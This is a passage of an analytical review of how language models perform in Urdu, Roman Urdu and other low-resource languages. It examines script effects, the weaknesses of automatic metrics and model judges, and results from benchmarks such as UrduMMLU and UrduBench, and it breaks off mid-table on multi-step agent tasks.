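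The translations also cast doubt on the results, because the paper doesn't explain who or what produced them or how the team chose the Roman spellings. In its example question, "cell wall" has become "koshish ki deewar", roughly "wall of effort". The same mistake appears in both scripts, so it shouldn't favour either. But errors like this would lower both Urdu scores, so some of the six to eight points GPT-5-Nano lost between English and Urdu may be due to mistranslated questions.

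*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) also offers a hint from hate-speech and emotion detection. It compares the labels that models give to Urdu posts with the labels they give to English translations of those posts. The labels changed least for Roman Urdu and for Roman Urdu mixed with English. The study treats this as only suggestive because it had one dataset of each kind. Consistent labels also aren't necessarily correct.

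### Evidence that Latin script makes things worse

Khan and Akter's idiom test suggests the opposite. They asked ten systems to translate 2,000 Urdu sentences, in both scripts, into English. Each sentence contained an idiom whose meaning is lost in a literal translation, such as "oont ke munh mein zeera" (a cumin seed in a camel's mouth), which means roughly "a drop in the ocean".

The main score was XCOMET, a neural network's estimate of how well a translation keeps the meaning. It was lower in Roman Urdu for nine of the ten systems and unchanged for the other. The table includes NLLB, a dedicated translation model:

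| System | XCOMET, Urdu script | XCOMET, Roman Urdu | chrF, Urdu script | chrF, Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 42.08 | 35.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 26.33 | 28.37 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 21.64 | 23.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 19.43 | 21.78 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 21.14 | 9.65 |

Three systems scored higher on chrF in Roman Urdu, but their XCOMET scores fell or stayed the same. XCOMET deserves more weight because it tracks human ratings of idioms better than chrF. But XCOMET normally uses the original sentence as well as the translation, so if it processes Roman Urdu poorly, it could give a good translation a low score. That problem can't explain the whole drop for Gemini-3, which also did worse on chrF, or for NLLB, whose chrF score fell by more than half.

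The loss appears to be far larger for Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. *Script Sensitivity* (Rajapakse and Weerasinghe, 2026) tested 24 open-weight models on 500 sentences in both Sinhala script and Latin letters. The median model's perplexity was 312 times higher on the romanised version.

That number greatly exaggerates the difference, because perplexity is an average per token and the two scripts need different numbers of tokens:

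Perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token)), where *N* is the number of tokens

Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 4,096 in both scripts. If the tokenizer splits the native form into 12 tokens, perplexity is the 12th root of 4,096, which is 2. If it splits the romanised form into two tokens, perplexity is the square root of 4,096, which is 64. The romanised form's perplexity is 32 times higher even though the model predicted the word equally well in both scripts.

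Sinhala script is an extreme case. Each letter takes three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. When a tokenizer splits the letters into bytes, many of the tokens are very easy to guess. This probably explains how Pythia-410M, a tiny and mostly English model, got the best score on Sinhala script, 2.58. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* points out that per-token perplexity can't rank models with different tokenizers. The same problem arises when one tokenizer processes two scripts.

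The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this could matter. Its perplexity was 3.22 in Sinhala script and 970.64 in Latin letters. If the native version had 5.9 times as many tokens as the romanised one, the model would have assigned both versions the same overall probability. The real token ratio may well be lower, in which case romanised Sinhala was harder for the model, but we can't tell by how much from the published scores.

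*Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older study, helps to explain why results vary so much by task. The researchers gave six models the same text in its original script, in Latin letters or in both. Latin letters alone made every model better at finding names, by one to five points, probably because many names look similar across languages once they are in the same script. Recognising a few familiar words is often enough to find a name, but not to understand a sentence. On one test of sorting sentences by topic, Latin letters alone made every model much worse. BLOOM-7B, for example, fell from 53.5 to 24.3.

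### Which explanations can these tests separate?

The studies differ in several ways at once. In the table, "equal training" means that the researchers trained models on the same amount of text in both scripts:

| Study | Who or what wrote the Latin-letter text | Equal training | Result for Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husain and colleagues | A program | Yes, in the added training | Better at writing, mixed at understanding |
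| *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* | Programs | Yes | About the same |
| Faheem and colleagues | Not stated | No | Usually slightly better |
| Khan and Akter | GPT-5, corrected by native speakers | No | Usually worse |
| Ma and colleagues | A program | No | Better for names, usually worse for topics |
| Verma and colleagues | A program | No | Worse, especially for Urdu |

**The amount of romanised text in training** is the best-supported explanation. In the two studies that trained on equal amounts of romanised and native-script text, Latin letters did little harm and sometimes helped. The large losses all come from models that had probably been trained on much less romanised text than native-script text. Latin letters therefore don't seem to be a serious obstacle in themselves. This is less certain for Urdu, which wasn't among the five languages in RomanSetu, and for real messages, since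 both studies trained on text romanised by software.

English terms could explain why Roman Urdu did well on medical questions and badly on idioms. The medical questions from Faheem and colleagues contain many English terms, while idioms consist mostly of ordinary Urdu words. Comparing the two studies can't confirm this explanation, because they also differ in task, models and scoring. The medical questions come from five older collections, and the word overlap between their English and Roman Urdu versions ranges from 0.24 to 0.39 depending on the collection. If English terms are responsible, Roman Urdu's advantage should be largest in the collections with the highest overlap. The published results combine all five collections, so this remains untested.

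**Spelling** is harder to assess, because none of the tests compares tidily spelled text with naturally typed text. The Roman Urdu half of the idiom test has only 7% more distinct words than the Urdu-script half, and spelling in real messages would vary much more. Converted text can also be harder to process because its spellings are unnatural. The program used in the romanised Nepali study, for example, wrote the country's name as "nepala". Husain and colleagues noticed in early trials that Llama 2 translated Hindi better from informal romanisation than from a rule-based version, which suggests that familiar spelling helps.

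However, spelling variation doesn't seem to explain the whole script gap. In *Script Gap* (2025), models did 5.4 points worse on romanised health messages even when the content was identical in both scripts.

Model size probably matters, but these tests can't separate its effect from that of training text, because larger models are often trained on more text and so have more exposure to romanised words. Gemini-3's XCOMET score fell by 0.07 when the idioms were in Roman Urdu, while the score of the much smaller Gemma 3-1B fell by 0.21. On romanised Sinhala, perplexity fell from 1,719 to 1,561 to 971 as Llama 3 models grew from one to three to eight billion parameters. These perplexities are comparable because the three models split text in the same way. Rajapakse and Weerasinghe found no link between size and performance across all 24 models, but differences between tokenizers could have hidden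 one.

A better experiment would use four Roman Urdu versions of each question, with either uniform or natural spelling and with English terms either kept or translated. It would also use two versions in Urdu script, one keeping the English terms and one translating them, and test models whose training data researchers could search for Roman Urdu. Researchers could then measure the effects of spelling and English terms separately, and check whether models trained on more Roman Urdu did better.

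## Why do automatic scores miss bad romanised writing?

Most of the tests so far measured how well models understand romanised text. A chatbot also has to write it, but few research teams have enough native speakers to read thousands of answers, so they usually have a program compare each answer with a reference text. One kind of program gives good Roman Urdu a low score because of its spelling, and another can give full marks to an answer that isn't in Urdu at all.

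### Scores that count matching words and letters

BLEU, the best-known score for translation, counts how many of an answer's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. For a single sentence:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on. The penalty applies only to answers shorter than the reference.

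The chrF score uses runs of one to six letters. It combines precision (P), the share of the answer's runs that occur in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's runs that occur in the answer. Recall has more weight:

chrF = 5 × P × R ÷ (4 × P + R)

Suppose the reference is "aadmi kya kar raha hai" (what is the man doing). One program writes the same sentence in other accepted spellings, and another gets the tense wrong:

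| Answer | Meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| admi kia kar raha hai | What is the man doing? | 0 | 70 |
| aadmi kya kar raha tha | What was the man doing? | 67 | 83 |

The correct answer matches three of five words, two of four word pairs and one of three triples, but neither of the two four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is zero. The wrong answer changes only the last word and does better on both scores. In practice, BLEU adds up the matches across a test set, so a total of zero is rare, but each respelled word still loses several matches.

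The same thing happens with real output. When Butt and colleagues had GPT-4o mini convert Urdu script into Roman Urdu, it scored 27.9 on BLEU and 67.9 on the character-level version. Their own converter scored 88.8 on BLEU when tested on the corpus it had learned from, but 24.9 on Dakshina, where other people had chosen the spellings. The drop was smaller, from 94.6 to 53.1, when it converted Roman Urdu into Urdu script, which has a standard spelling. Dakshina also covers different subjects, but the larger drop for Roman Urdu suggests that the score partly measures whether a program has learned one corpus's spellings.

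Butt and colleagues suggest using several references for each sentence. This would work for the example above, but a sentence of ten words with two spellings each has 1,024 versions. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) reports that extra references raised BLEU by only about 0.2 to 0.5 points in a test of translation involving Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique whose spelling also varies.

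Another option is to ignore the spelling differences that matter least. *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) found that about 90% of spelling changes in a collection of Roman Urdu text messages added or dropped a vowel, an h or an n. Khan and Akter recommend matching words by sound for this reason. But a program that ignored vowels would treat "raha" and "rahi", the masculine and feminine forms of the same verb, as identical, so it would miss the common grammatical mistake of using one for the other.

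Researchers can also convert the answers into native script before scoring them, as Husain and colleagues did. This removes most of the spelling variation, but the converter makes mistakes that lower the romanised answers' scores. Conversion can also hide bad romanised writing, because it corrects odd spellings that a reader would notice.

### Scores that compare embeddings

More generally, overlap scores can't detect a paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

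Their alternative compares embeddings instead of spellings. BERTScore gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it, and pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. It then averages these similarities in both directions and combines the two averages into an F1 score. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

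similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

BGE-M3, which Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *M3-Embedding*, can represent a whole text as one embedding. Its training data included translated sentence pairs, so that texts with the same meaning would have similar embeddings in different languages. Researchers can therefore compare a Hindi answer directly with an English original, without a Hindi reference.

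That convenience creates a serious flaw, because the text most similar to an English original is the original itself. If a model returns the English unchanged instead of writing romanised Telugu, the output's similarity to the original is exactly 1, which a real Telugu answer will almost never reach.

BERTScore has a further problem with romanised text because researchers often run it on multilingual BERT, an older model that learned languages such as Nepali mainly in their native scripts. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* notes that nobody has validated BERTScore for romanised Nepali. In that study, 92% of one model's answers were mostly English before training, yet its BERTScore was 0.545, compared with 0.757 after it learned to write romanised Nepali. A version of chrF showed a clearer gap, with scores of 13.7 before training and 30.6 after.

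### A test of romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026). Four models had to rewrite 142 English questions and answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They had to use only Latin letters and mix in English where it sounded natural. This produced 1,704 answers. The task was closer to translation than to ordinary chat, because the models already had each answer in English.

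The team measured similarity to the English answer with BGE-M3 and BERTScore. They gave a score of zero to any answer that was empty, copied the English word for word, contained native script or got stuck repeating itself. These failures stayed in the average:

average score = share of valid answers × average score of valid answers

The main failures differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash mixed other scripts into 24 of its 142 Telugu answers (16.9%), 19 Kannada answers and 8 Hindi answers. Some of the Telugu answers had whole paragraphs in Telugu script, and one contained a Russian word. Google already had newer models, so this result is weak evidence about its current ones.

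Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never used native script, but its output often stayed in English. It returned exact copies of the English text for 16 Telugu answers, 19 Kannada answers and 3 Hindi answers. Exact and near-copies together made up 16.2% of its Kannada answers. Without the zero rule, the exact Telugu copies scored a perfect 1.000 on both BERTScore and BGE-M3, while the model's actual romanised Telugu averaged only 0.67 on BGE-M3. Across all of Qwen's output, the share of English words had a correlation of 0.955 with BERTScore and 0.805 with BGE-M3.

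Native script hardly affected similarity either. The Telugu answer with the Russian word scored 0.81 on BGE-M3, but a native speaker gave it 3 out of 12. The similarity score is defensible because most of the meaning had survived, but BGE-M3 doesn't measure whether someone who reads only Latin letters could use the answer.

The zero rule is a sensible correction, though Sharma and colleagues overstate its effect. They write that leaving out the failures would have raised Gemini's Telugu score from 0.630 to about 0.82, level with GPT-5.5. Their table gives 25 failures out of 142, which implies a score of 0.630 × 142 ÷ 117, or 0.76, still below GPT-5.5's 0.794.

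### What native speakers thought of the answers

One native speaker of each language rated 24 answers, 72 in all. The reported total has a maximum of 12 points, for naturalness, grammar, word choice, register (whether the tone suits the situation) and usability:

| Model | BGE-M3 similarity | Failed answers, of 426 | Naturalness, of 3 | Readers' total, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.790 | 2 | 2.49 | 10.73 |
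| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.786 | 9 | 2.05 | 9.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.686 | 54 | 1.89 | 8.91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 40 | 0.76 | 4.48 |

Reader ratings and similarity scores put the models in the same order, but GPT-5.5 led Claude by 1.43 points in the reader ratings and by only 0.004 on similarity. Even that 0.004 lead exists only because failed answers were scored as zero. Without those answers, Claude is slightly ahead on similarity, at about 0.803 compared with 0.794.

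Sharma and colleagues divide 1.43 by 0.004 and conclude that the automatic score underestimates the difference "357×". This ratio means very little, because the readers' scale runs to 12 and the automatic one to 1. If the readers had rated the same answers out of 120, it would have been 3,570. Dividing the readers' scores by 12 lowers it to about 30, and dividing each gap by the range between the best and worst models on the same scale gives about 9. The difference is still bigger in the readers' scores than in BGE-M3's, but there is no natural way to say how many times bigger.

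The two scores also cover different answers. The similarity averages include all 426 answers from each model, while the readers saw about 18 per model if the sample was evenly divided. The team chose many of these because they contained native script, were mostly English but scored well, or had very different BGE-M3 and BERTScore results. This helps show what goes wrong, but it exaggerates how often readers and automatic scores disagree. The sample is also small. If readers' scores for a model typically varied by three points around its average, the margin of error on a difference between two models with 18 answers each would be about two points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

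Each language had one reader, so a lower score could mean either worse answers or a stricter reader. Kannada averaged 7.11 and Telugu 6.89, for example, but different people gave those scores. The readers' total also leaves out faithfulness to the original meaning, which was on the full rating form and is the quality BGE-M3 comes closest to measuring. Some of the disagreement between the readers' total and BGE-M3 may therefore arise because they measure different qualities.

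The readers described Gemini's answers in all three languages as too formal for a casual chat, and one of GPT-5.5's Kannada answers as "almost English". Sharma and colleagues also noticed answers that kept English sentence structure and replaced the words one by one. They call Claude's prose the most natural, but the readers preferred GPT-5.5's in their naturalness ratings.

### Can a language model do the rating?

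Unlike BLEU, a language model can follow instructions about how to score an answer. In *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024), a study of Urdu models, the prompt for judging transliteration includes a reminder that words can have different spellings. In principle, such a judge could accept both "kya" and "kia" and still penalise an answer in the wrong script.

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 also scored the answers, but its ratings matched the readers' poorly, differing by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one Gemini answer 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3. Claude was also one of the models being tested, and the readers had its score as a "calibration anchor", though they were told to rate each answer afresh. If the anchor influenced them, it probably made the agreement look better than it was.

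Gawande and Singh (2026), in *IndicTalk*, provide a comparison between scripts. They had a model write conversations in nine Indian languages mixed with English, once with the Indian language in native script and once entirely in Latin letters. Two models and a group of graduate students rated them out of 5. These are the averages across the nine languages:

| Rater | Native script | Romanised | Difference |
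|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.29 | 4.23 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.04 | 4.00 | 0.04 |
| Students | 3.93 | 3.41 | 0.52 |

The students preferred native script in every language except Hindi, while the models scored both scripts almost equally. This suggests that models miss problems specific to romanised writing, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The students rated only ten conversations per language and script, compared with 500 for the models. Unlike the models, the students were also told to be strict and penalise spelling mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B had also written the conversations it rated, though Gemini had not.

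Researchers often use models as judges without checking their judgments against people's or against known answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did no such check, and others checked only in English, where checks are least likely to be needed.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, describe a more promising use of model judges. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three judges compare the two English versions. The judges don't need to know the other language, and the team checked their ratings against those of professional annotators. The method would need a further check to work for Roman Urdu, because a model that kept the sentence in English throughout would get a perfect score. Burkert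 and colleagues also excluded languages without settled spelling. In a separate test with deliberately difficult sentences, even the best models often accepted bad grammar, which is another reason to doubt a model's judgement that a text reads well.

### What a sound test needs

A test should first check whether each answer is in the right language and script, and report the failures separately. Otherwise, a model that always writes mediocre Telugu can get the same average score as one that writes good Telugu four times out of five and English the fifth time. The script check is easy to automate, but the language check needs care in Roman Urdu because some words are spelled like common English ones. The romanised Nepali study flagged an answer as English if at least 15% of its words were on a list of common English words. By that rule, a short message such as "main to so gaya" would probably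 count as English.

For answers that pass, chrF scores against several human spellings can still catch text in the wrong language variety, and embeddings can indicate whether the meaning survived, but neither can replace native readers. Khan and Akter's idiom study is a better model for the human evaluation, even though its translations were into English. Three raters scored 100 translations from each of ten systems without knowing which system had produced them, and their agreement was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

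The readers should rate every model's answers to the same randomly chosen questions. With 100 answers per model and the same three-point variation as before, the margin of error would fall from two points to about 0.8, small enough to detect a gap like the one between GPT-5.5 and Claude. The questions should also come from people who type in the language. Questions translated from English can miss local subjects, and they don't test whether a model can reply naturally to a hurried message full of abbreviations.

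## How far behind English are current models in Urdu and other low-resource languages?

The size of the gap depends on the task. The best models of mid-2026 answered about 97% of school science questions in Urdu script correctly, so they can't have been much better in English. They did far worse on Urdu literature. Language also made a large difference on tasks with many steps, such as reorganising a calendar, but the main test of this includes Hindi, not Urdu. All of this evidence comes from tidy text in native script, so results for Roman Urdu messages could be quite different.

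### Exam questions written in Urdu

Most Urdu tests for language models are translations of English ones. *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 26,389 multiple-choice questions originally written in Urdu, mainly for Pakistani pupils in grades 9 to 12. About half came from exam-preparation websites that publish the answers, and the rest from exam papers without an answer key.

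The team used language models to extract the questions from scanned papers, then had 17 annotators answer them. All but one were native speakers, and all could look facts up online. Two annotators answered each question, and the team kept a question only if both chose the same option and neither was unsure or reported a problem. This removed 3,106 of 17,565 questions. When both annotators gave a usable answer, they agreed 90% of the time.

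Thirty models then answered the questions without any solved examples. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers for seven of the models, with instructions in Urdu:

| Model | Science, maths and computing | Social sciences | Humanities | Urdu literature only | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.8 | 92.3 | 85.5 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
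| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.1 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 89.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 72.9 | 62.1 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.4 | 88.8 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.9 | 82.1 | 63.4 | 51.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 32.1 | 43.9 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model to score above 85%. The five strongest models scored almost the same in science, so the humanities largely determined their order. Literature makes up 5,859 questions, more than a fifth of the test, so it has a big influence on the totals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30 points lower in the humanities than in science, but it got about 82% of the humanities questions outside literature right, so literature accounts for roughly half of the gap.

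Small models did much worse. Among those with up to 25 billion parameters, the best scored about 57%, and two tuned for Urdu scored below 35%.

### Do models fail to read Urdu, or lack the knowledge?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 98.7% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 54.6% of the literature questions. A model that read Urdu badly would get the physics questions wrong too. One literature question is about which subject Khwaja Dil Muhammad taught. The sentence is simple, so a model that gets it wrong probably lacks information about him.

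Switching the instructions from English to Urdu changed the overall score by less than one point for most models that reliably followed the answer format. GPT-5.4 was an exception, rising from 80.9% to 84.3%. The questions were in Urdu both times, so the comparison shows only that these models had no trouble following Urdu instructions.

An inconsistency in the tests provides a further clue. Tabassum and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode switched on for the Urdu instructions and off for the English ones. They rightly left this model out of their conclusions about instruction language. But a closely related model, Qwen3.6-27B, changed by only half a point between the two languages, so most of the difference below is probably due to reasoning:

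| Subject | Reasoning off, English instructions | Reasoning on, Urdu instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86.6% | 96.9% |
| Pakistan studies | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| Urdu literature | 46.1% | 46.1% |

Reasoning can help a model do a calculation or rule out unlikely answers, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Five solved examples didn't supply the missing facts either, and they raised the average score of four small models by less than three points.

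Some models do well on some local subjects, so "missing local knowledge" is too broad a description. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95% on both Pakistan studies and Islamic studies, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 90% or more on each. Plenty of English text covers Pakistan's history and Islam, and models can use what they learned from it when they answer in Urdu. Much less English text discusses the details of Urdu poetry and prose.

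Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain the low scores on the test's hardest subject, a set of aptitude puzzles such as analogies and number series. No model got more than 60% of these right, and reasoning raised Qwen's score by only two points.

Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of exposure in training from differences in sources, difficulty or the quality of the answer key. The science questions may be easier. Only 16 of the 5,113 are labelled in the upper two of the four grades, whereas the humanities and social sciences questions cover all four. The answer key may also contain errors, since annotators aimed to spend 15 to 30 seconds on each question, including any online search, and a fact about chemistry is usually quicker to check than one about a minor poet. The literature questions also cover classical poetry, whose language is unlike modern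 prose, so models may get some of them wrong because they misread the Urdu.

The test has no English version, so the results don't measure how far Urdu is behind. A score of 90% in Urdu doesn't mean that Urdu is ten points behind English, and models may also do worse on English poetry than on physics. Researchers could translate the Pakistan studies questions into English to get a fair comparison, but many questions about poetry and grammar would make no sense in translation. There is no Roman Urdu version either, though it would be easier to produce, and comparing its scores with those in Urdu script would directly measure the script gap on local subjects.

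### Are translated questions harder than local ones?

Translated tests do have an English original to compare with. One of the largest, MMLU-ProX, is a version of a difficult English knowledge test in 29 languages, including Urdu. Language models translated the questions, and experts reviewed the translations. Tabassum and colleagues gave both tests to five models in nine shared subjects. They reduced the translated questions to four options so that guessing was equally likely to succeed on both tests.

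All five models did better on the questions written in Urdu, by 3.4 to 8.4 points on average. Two of them show how much this varied by subject:

| Subject | Gemma 4 31B, written in Urdu | Gemma 4 31B, translated | Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning, written in Urdu | Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 68.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Physics | 95.7% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 89.0% |
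| Economics | 84.7% | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| Average of nine subjects | 91.5% | 83.5% | 94.3% | 90.9% |

The translated questions are longer, with a median of 112 characters compared with 39, so their lower scores may not be due to bad translation. Gemma's 25-point gap in mathematics doesn't appear for Qwen with reasoning. Reasoning would not have helped if faulty Urdu had made the translated problems unanswerable, so Gemma more likely did badly because those problems require more reasoning.

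Translation does cause some errors, such as "wall of effort" for "cell wall" in the medical test by Faheem and colleagues. Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) took more precautions when they translated four English tests of reasoning and general knowledge for *UrduBench*. Four programs translated each question, GPT-5.1 picked the best version or combined them, and native speakers made the final choice. For the multiple-choice tests, the programs translated the options together with the question, because options translated separately may not fit the question's grammar. For example, when a program translated the option "puppies learning new tricks" alone, it produced a complete sentence, which could not follow "The sun is responsible for".

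The study covers 23 open-weight models with one to about 14 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading chatbots. These are the Urdu scores of four of them:

| Model | School maths (MGSM) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | Science facts (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.8% | 70.0% | 49.4% | 37.4% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 72.4% | 49.6% | 59.3% | 32.8% |
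| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 22.4% | 52.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.2% | 69.2% | 19.4% | 31.8% |
| Blind guessing | About 0% | About 0% | 20% | 25% |

Gemma 3 12B had the best average, 59.4%. Larger models did not always do better: Gemma 3 4B outperformed several models with seven or eight billion parameters overall. Most models did better at school maths when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Gemma 3 4B's score, for example, rose from 54.8% to 64.0%.

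Shafique and colleagues conclude that performance on common-sense and factual questions carries over to Urdu more reliably than performance on maths, because scores on those questions vary less between models. For the science facts, a simpler explanation is that nearly every model was close to guessing, since all 23 scored between 26.6% and 37.4%. The DeepSeek model's results are also odd, because it solved 69% of the harder maths problems in Urdu but did no better than chance on common sense. This may be because its training neglected common sense, or because of how the test scores multiple-choice answers.

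### Can models tell good Urdu grammar from bad?

A model could also have a weak grasp of the language itself. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,696 pairs of nearly identical Urdu sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. A pair might contrast "larki ja rahi hai" (the girl is going) with "larki ja raha hai", which wrongly uses the masculine verb. The real pairs are in Urdu script and cover ten areas of grammar. Human annotators agreed with each other 96.1% of the time.

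GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the right sentence in 97.4% of pairs when the prompt emphasized grammar, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It did nearly as well as people on regular patterns, such as the ending "ne" that Urdu adds to the subject of many past-tense sentences. All the models did worse on flexible word order and on verbs far from their subject. In "the girl whose brothers live in Lahore is going", for example, the Urdu verb must agree with "girl" even though "brothers" is closer.

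Burkert and colleagues got similar results in other languages when they asked models whether single sentences contained a mistake. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary mistakes. On sentences that linguists had chosen because they fooled earlier models, the best score was 0.36. Basic grammar therefore doesn't seem to be a major weakness of recent models, at least in standard spelling. But recognising a good sentence is easier than writing one, and readers have found many faults in what models write in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada.

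### How a gap can seem to shrink or grow

To find out whether models are catching up in other languages, researchers often subtract the score in another language from the score in English. This can mislead because no score can go above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test few go far below the level of guessing. Here are three imaginary models on a test with four options:

| Model | English | Urdu | Gap |
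|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 28% | 26% | 2 points |
| Average | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Strong | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The gap is small for the weak model because it is guessing in both languages, and for the strong model because the test is too easy. On harder questions, the strong model might score 70% in English and 55% in Urdu, as the average model does on this test.

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two Google models. The average gap between English and 28 other languages was 2.7 points for Gemma 3 1B and 6.4 points for the much larger Gemma 3 27B. The larger model's gap was wider because it answered more questions correctly in English and so had more room to drop in other languages, not because it was worse at carrying knowledge over from English.

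The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, proposed a measure that corrects for this. They put each question to a model ten times in English and ten times in each other language. For every question, *s* is the share of correct answers in English and *t* is the average share in the other languages. They then fitted a straight line through zero, whose slope is the model's score:

HAT score = Σ (*s* × *t*) ÷ Σ (*s*²)

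A score of 1 means that a model does as well in other languages as in English. A model that scores 0.75 and answers a question correctly eight times out of ten in English would do so about six times out of ten in another language. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.58 and the 27B model scored 0.77, so the larger model transferred better by this measure, even though its gap was wider.

The HAT score doesn't entirely solve the problem of easy tests. If a model gets nearly every question right in English, the score compares languages only on questions that are easy for the model, which will probably get most of them right in other languages too.

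### Is the gap closing?

Bajpai and colleagues compared models trained on data up to 2024 with models trained on later data. The clearest gain was on a shorter version of MMLU-ProX, which includes Urdu among its 28 non-English languages. The median HAT score on that test rose from 0.75 to 0.93. On school maths, tested in ten languages that don't include Urdu, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. They describe both tests as nearly solved and call for harder ones.

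The first increase probably overstates the progress. The team moved newer models into the older group if their results fitted better there. On MMLU-ProX, this applied to five of the 12 newer entries, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The "new" median therefore comes from the newer models that were closest to equal performance. The team reports that the improvement also appears when they group models strictly by date, but some of it may be due to newer models having been trained on the test questions.

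A third test, ECLeKTic, showed no clear progress. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and models have to answer them in another. One German example asks which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was in. Performance dropped more when the two languages had different scripts, with an average HAT score of 0.62, compared with 0.79 when they shared one. On the two reasoning tests, script made almost no difference.

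This fits the results from UrduMMLU. Once models have learned a method, they can apply it in almost any major language, but they often can't recall a fact in one language if they learned it in another. Bajpai and colleagues consider recall less important in practice because chatbots can search the web, but that is less reassuring for a language with few web pages.

Translation into low-resource languages has also improved. Burkert and colleagues ran their back-translation test in 29 languages on 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. The scores given here are for the harder half of the sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over that period, the average for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. For nine high-resource languages, such as German and Chinese, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85.

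The gap between the groups fell from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because the high-resource languages had little room to improve. But the low-resource languages also made up a larger share of their shortfall from a perfect score. Their shortfall fell by 27%, from 0.67 to 0.49, while that of the high-resource languages fell by about 17%, from 0.18 to 0.15. So the low-resource languages seem to be catching up, though these are trends across different models, few of which date from before 2025.

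The improvement may not apply equally to Urdu, which Burkert and colleagues didn't test. Their low-resource group includes Assamese, Tagalog and Fijian, while Nepali is in the middle group. Across all the languages they tested, those with a larger share of web pages in Common Crawl tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.86, with the share on a logarithmic scale). German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29.

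Maltese is an exception. It makes up only about 0.003% of the web pages but scored about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which gives it a large supply of professional translations.

### Tasks with many steps

AI companies increasingly sell agents, models that use other software to complete a task. Small differences between languages can matter more for agents because one mistake can spoil the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time in English and 97% of the time in Urdu, and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task 67% of the time in English but only 54% of the time in Urdu.

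Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, measured this at Meta with a simulated phone that has apps such as email and a calendar. A language model translated both the tasks and the contents of the phone from English into ten languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian. In the table, an agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts:

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points | Share of English score kept |
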